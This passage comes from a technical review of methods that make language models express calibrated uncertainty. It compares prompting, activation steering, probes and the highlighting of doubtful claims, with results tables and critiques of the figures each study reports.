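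Zhou and colleagues report that the full method reduced ECE by up to 39.8% and improved AUROC by up to 43.3%. These are the best results across seven benchmarks, and the models tested are now old. The two factors after the mean are never above 1, so the formula can lower the average confidence but never raise it. It therefore suits overconfident models, but would worsen the calibration of an underconfident one.

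In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) try to improve how answers express uncertainty in words rather than as a number. They adapt the earlier measure by Yona and colleagues, sampling 20 responses for each question. The score gives equal weight to every level of support among the samples, and a score of 1 means that every claim is worded as firmly as its support warrants. Without special instructions, the 16 models they tested averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with about 0.5 for a model that never hedges.

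Their remedy is a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, which describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten versions. The table gives average scores on PopQA, with ranges where the average differed between the two models' prompts.

| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | Prompt with examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
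|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

At least half of the improvement came from the prompts with hedges alone. The scores also can't show by themselves that the hedges fell on the doubtful claims. A model that put the same medium hedge on every claim, with a firmness of 0.5, would be off by 0.25 on average and score about 0.75, as high as the best result in the table. A correlation between firmness and support would be better evidence, but Liu and colleagues found that it was weak in most models with simpler prompts.

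### Steering the number to match a probe

Miao and Ungar read the internal signal directly and then make the model state it. They had found that different directions in the activations predict accuracy and stated confidence, so their method uses one to set the other. It has two stages:

1. The model gets a mathematics problem with an instruction to solve it. Before it starts writing, a probe predicts the share of attempts that would succeed. A correction fitted on other problems turns the prediction into a target, for example 30%.
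2. The model gets the problem again, with an instruction only to rate its confidence. The program adds the direction for stated confidence at whatever strength should produce an average rating of 30%.

To choose the strength, the researchers tried values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 on validation problems and recorded the average rating at each. They then used the resulting curve to find the strength that corresponded to the target rating. The final confidence is the mean of 50 steered ratings.

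| Model | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, steered | Brier, stated | Brier, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4–7-fold improvement in ECE over the unsteered ratings, but the table's figures give ratios of 4.0 for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. The Brier scores are low partly because the study compares each mean rating with the share of 50 solutions that were right, not with a single right or wrong answer. SteerConf may have done badly on Llama because the study's models seem to be base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions such as "be very cautious".

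The comparison doesn't include printing the probe's estimate directly, which is the most obvious alternative. A program that already has a calibrated estimate of 30% doesn't need a second pass and 50 ratings to get the same number. If the probe is wrong, the steered model will state the wrong number too. The experiment shows that developers can control the stated number precisely, but not that the model has learned to use its own signal.

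All the calibration results come from one set of mathematics problems. The steering direction transferred to other subjects, though sometimes weakly. With a direction built from mathematics, Qwen's average rating on trivia was 59% without steering and moved only between 53% and 64% at strengths from −0.75 to 0.75. Directions from base models also worked on assistants, but the ratings did not change in proportion to the strength. The rating from the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B was 88% without steering, 86% at −0.25 and 11% at −0.75.

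### Steering the wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, steer the wording of the answer itself. They define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore has more verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". In practice, a second language model assigns the score.

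The direction is again a difference between average activations, here for the questions that a model answered with the most and the least verbal uncertainty. When a detector flags an answer as probably wrong, the program adds the direction with a strength of

$$\alpha(x) = \text{clip}\bigl(su(x) - vu(x),\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

Here $su$ is the semantic entropy of sampled answers, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $vu$ is the verbal uncertainty. The clip function keeps the result between 0 and a maximum, so the program adds doubt when the samples disagree more than the wording suggests and never removes any.

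The table gives averages over three sets of short factual questions. Before steering, practically all wrong answers sounded confident.

| Model | Wrong and confident, before | Wrong and confident, after | All wrong answers, after | Right, before and after | Refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 22.3% | 25.7% | 48.5%, 46.4% | 19.1%, 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 29.1% | 35.4% | 45.3%, 43.4% | 7.8%, 21.2% |
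| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 35.7%, 34.9% | 16.2%, 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% | 23.5% | 27.0% | 64.1%, 62.9% | 6.1%, 10.1% |

With Ji and colleagues' method, confident errors fell by about 30% on average. Much of the reduction came from refusals, although they contrast the method with abstention. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points. Of that, 6.7 points came from a drop in wrong answers of all kinds, mostly because the model now declined to answer, and the other 3.4 points came from wrong answers that now carried a hedge. Mistral shows the same pattern, but hedges account for more than half of the reduction in the other two models.

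On trivia questions, adding a random vector to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for flagged answers reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, and adding the uncertainty direction reduced them to 19.0%. Most of the effect on trivia therefore came from disturbing the activations in any direction. The uncertainty direction did much better than a random vector on the other two sets. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, confident errors were 26.2% with the uncertainty direction and 35.2% with a random vector. A direction built from trivia worked almost as well on these two sets as directions built from those sets.

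Sampling several answers to measure their disagreement takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried probes that predict both kinds of uncertainty from the end of the question, before the model starts its answer. With the probes, confident errors on PopQA fell from 33.7% to 29.7%, compared with 21.6% with sampling. Correct answers also became more hesitant, with an average verbal uncertainty of 0.39 instead of 0.20.

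### Truer answers and visible doubt

When Ji and colleagues steered four models, all four gave slightly fewer correct answers. This is unsurprising, since adding doubt doesn't supply the missing fact. Older methods use the activations to change which answer the model gives.

Miao and Ungar cite *Inference-Time Intervention*, by Li and colleagues (2023), for the finding that steering can make answers more truthful. That method uses probes to find attention heads whose activations differ between true and false answers, then shifts those activations while the model writes. Ji and colleagues list DoLa, also from 2023, among the methods that aim for more factual text. The name stands for "decoding by contrasting layers". DoLa favors tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one:

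$$\text{score}(t) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{last}}(t)}{p_{\text{early}}(t)}$$

Suppose an early layer gives "Sydney" 50% and "Canberra" 20% as the capital of Australia, and the last layer gives them 45% and 40%. Ordinary generation would favor Sydney, but DoLa favors Canberra because its probability doubled between the two layers while Sydney's fell. The idea is that later layers add factual knowledge to the associations in earlier layers. If the model has learned a falsehood, the later layers will strengthen the wrong answer.

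If a method corrected two of the four wrong answers in the ten-answer example, accuracy would rise from 60% to 80%, as it did when the program declined five questions, and the user would still get all ten answers. But because this method doesn't make doubt visible, nothing in the text would show which two answers were still wrong.

Later experiments support using activations to improve answers, although their methods select or correct text instead of shifting it towards the truth. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among sampled answers, and Prasad and colleagues used probes to flag claims for Gemma to correct. Both methods use considerably more computation than generating a single answer.

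### Cost, access and side effects

A developer who runs an open model can use a probe with little extra computation, since the network computes the activations anyway. Someone who rents a commercial model usually sees only its text and has to pay for repeated answers to estimate the model's uncertainty.

| Method | Extra work for each question | Access | Evidence on new subjects | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
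| Conformal abstention (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues) | Ten more answers and a comparison | Text, or token probabilities for the finer score | The bound holds only for questions like the calibration set | Declined 65% of trivia questions at a 10% bound |
| SteerConf (Zhou and colleagues) | Five answers instead of one | Text | Seven benchmarks, no retraining | Can only lower the average confidence |
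| MetaFaith (Liu and colleagues) | A longer prompt | Text | The same prompts on ten datasets | Accuracy largely unchanged |
| Two-stage steering (Miao and Ungar) | A second pass, with 50 ratings in the experiment | Activations | The direction transfers; calibration tested only on mathematics | The answer doesn't change |
| Steered wording (Ji and colleagues) | Several answers, or two probes | Activations | A trivia direction worked on two other sets | Right answers fell by 0.8 to 2.1 points and refusals rose by 4.0 to 13.4 |

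Miao and Ungar have the model answer in one pass and rate itself in another, because when it did both in the same response, steering the rating more strongly also reduced the model's accuracy.

For a commercial model, a MetaFaith prompt is easy enough to try first, provided the developer checks that the hedges are attached to the right claims. With an open model and a few thousand marked answers, a corrected probe estimate would be a sensible baseline that more complicated methods should have to beat. Both still need testing on the questions users actually ask. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe, for example, was much less well calibrated on questions from a different news source.

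### A warning beside the text

A program could also leave the answer as it is and color the doubtful words. Obeso and colleagues' detector for invented names, dates and citations works word by word, so a reader could see which parts of a biography to check.

It is debatable whether this counts as the model expressing uncertainty, because a probe can measure a model's uncertainty without the model having learned to report it. It helps to ask why the expressed doubt differs between questions. A MetaFaith prompt is the same for every question, so if a model hedges on one answer and not on another, the difference comes from the model. With colored words, the difference comes from the probe. Ji and colleagues' steering and the two-stage pipeline are mixed cases, because the model writes the words but an outside measurement sets the amount of doubt. Only hedging that the model varies by itself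 counts directly against premise 3.

A mark that appears only on the reader's screen isn't part of the text the model continues from, so it can't affect the rest of the answer. The model may keep building on a claim that the reader sees in red. When Prasad and colleagues placed corrections in the text itself, Gemma made fewer unsupported claims in the rest of its answer.

Readers may also take a lack of color as confirmation that a claim is supported. Prasad and colleagues' probes missed more than a third of the original Gemma's unsupported claims. Coloring only the claims the probes caught would leave six or seven unsupported claims uncolored in each long answer.

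Most of the evidence on how people respond to such warnings comes from uncertainty expressed in words. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which these expressions made users more cautious, helped them judge a system's credibility and improved their results when they worked with it. In their own study, people preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time, but people can prefer a response that doesn't improve their decisions. Liu and colleagues also warn designers not to assume that better wording has solved over-reliance. A test of colored text would have to give readers the same answers with and without the color, then count how many errors they catch and how many true claims they reject.
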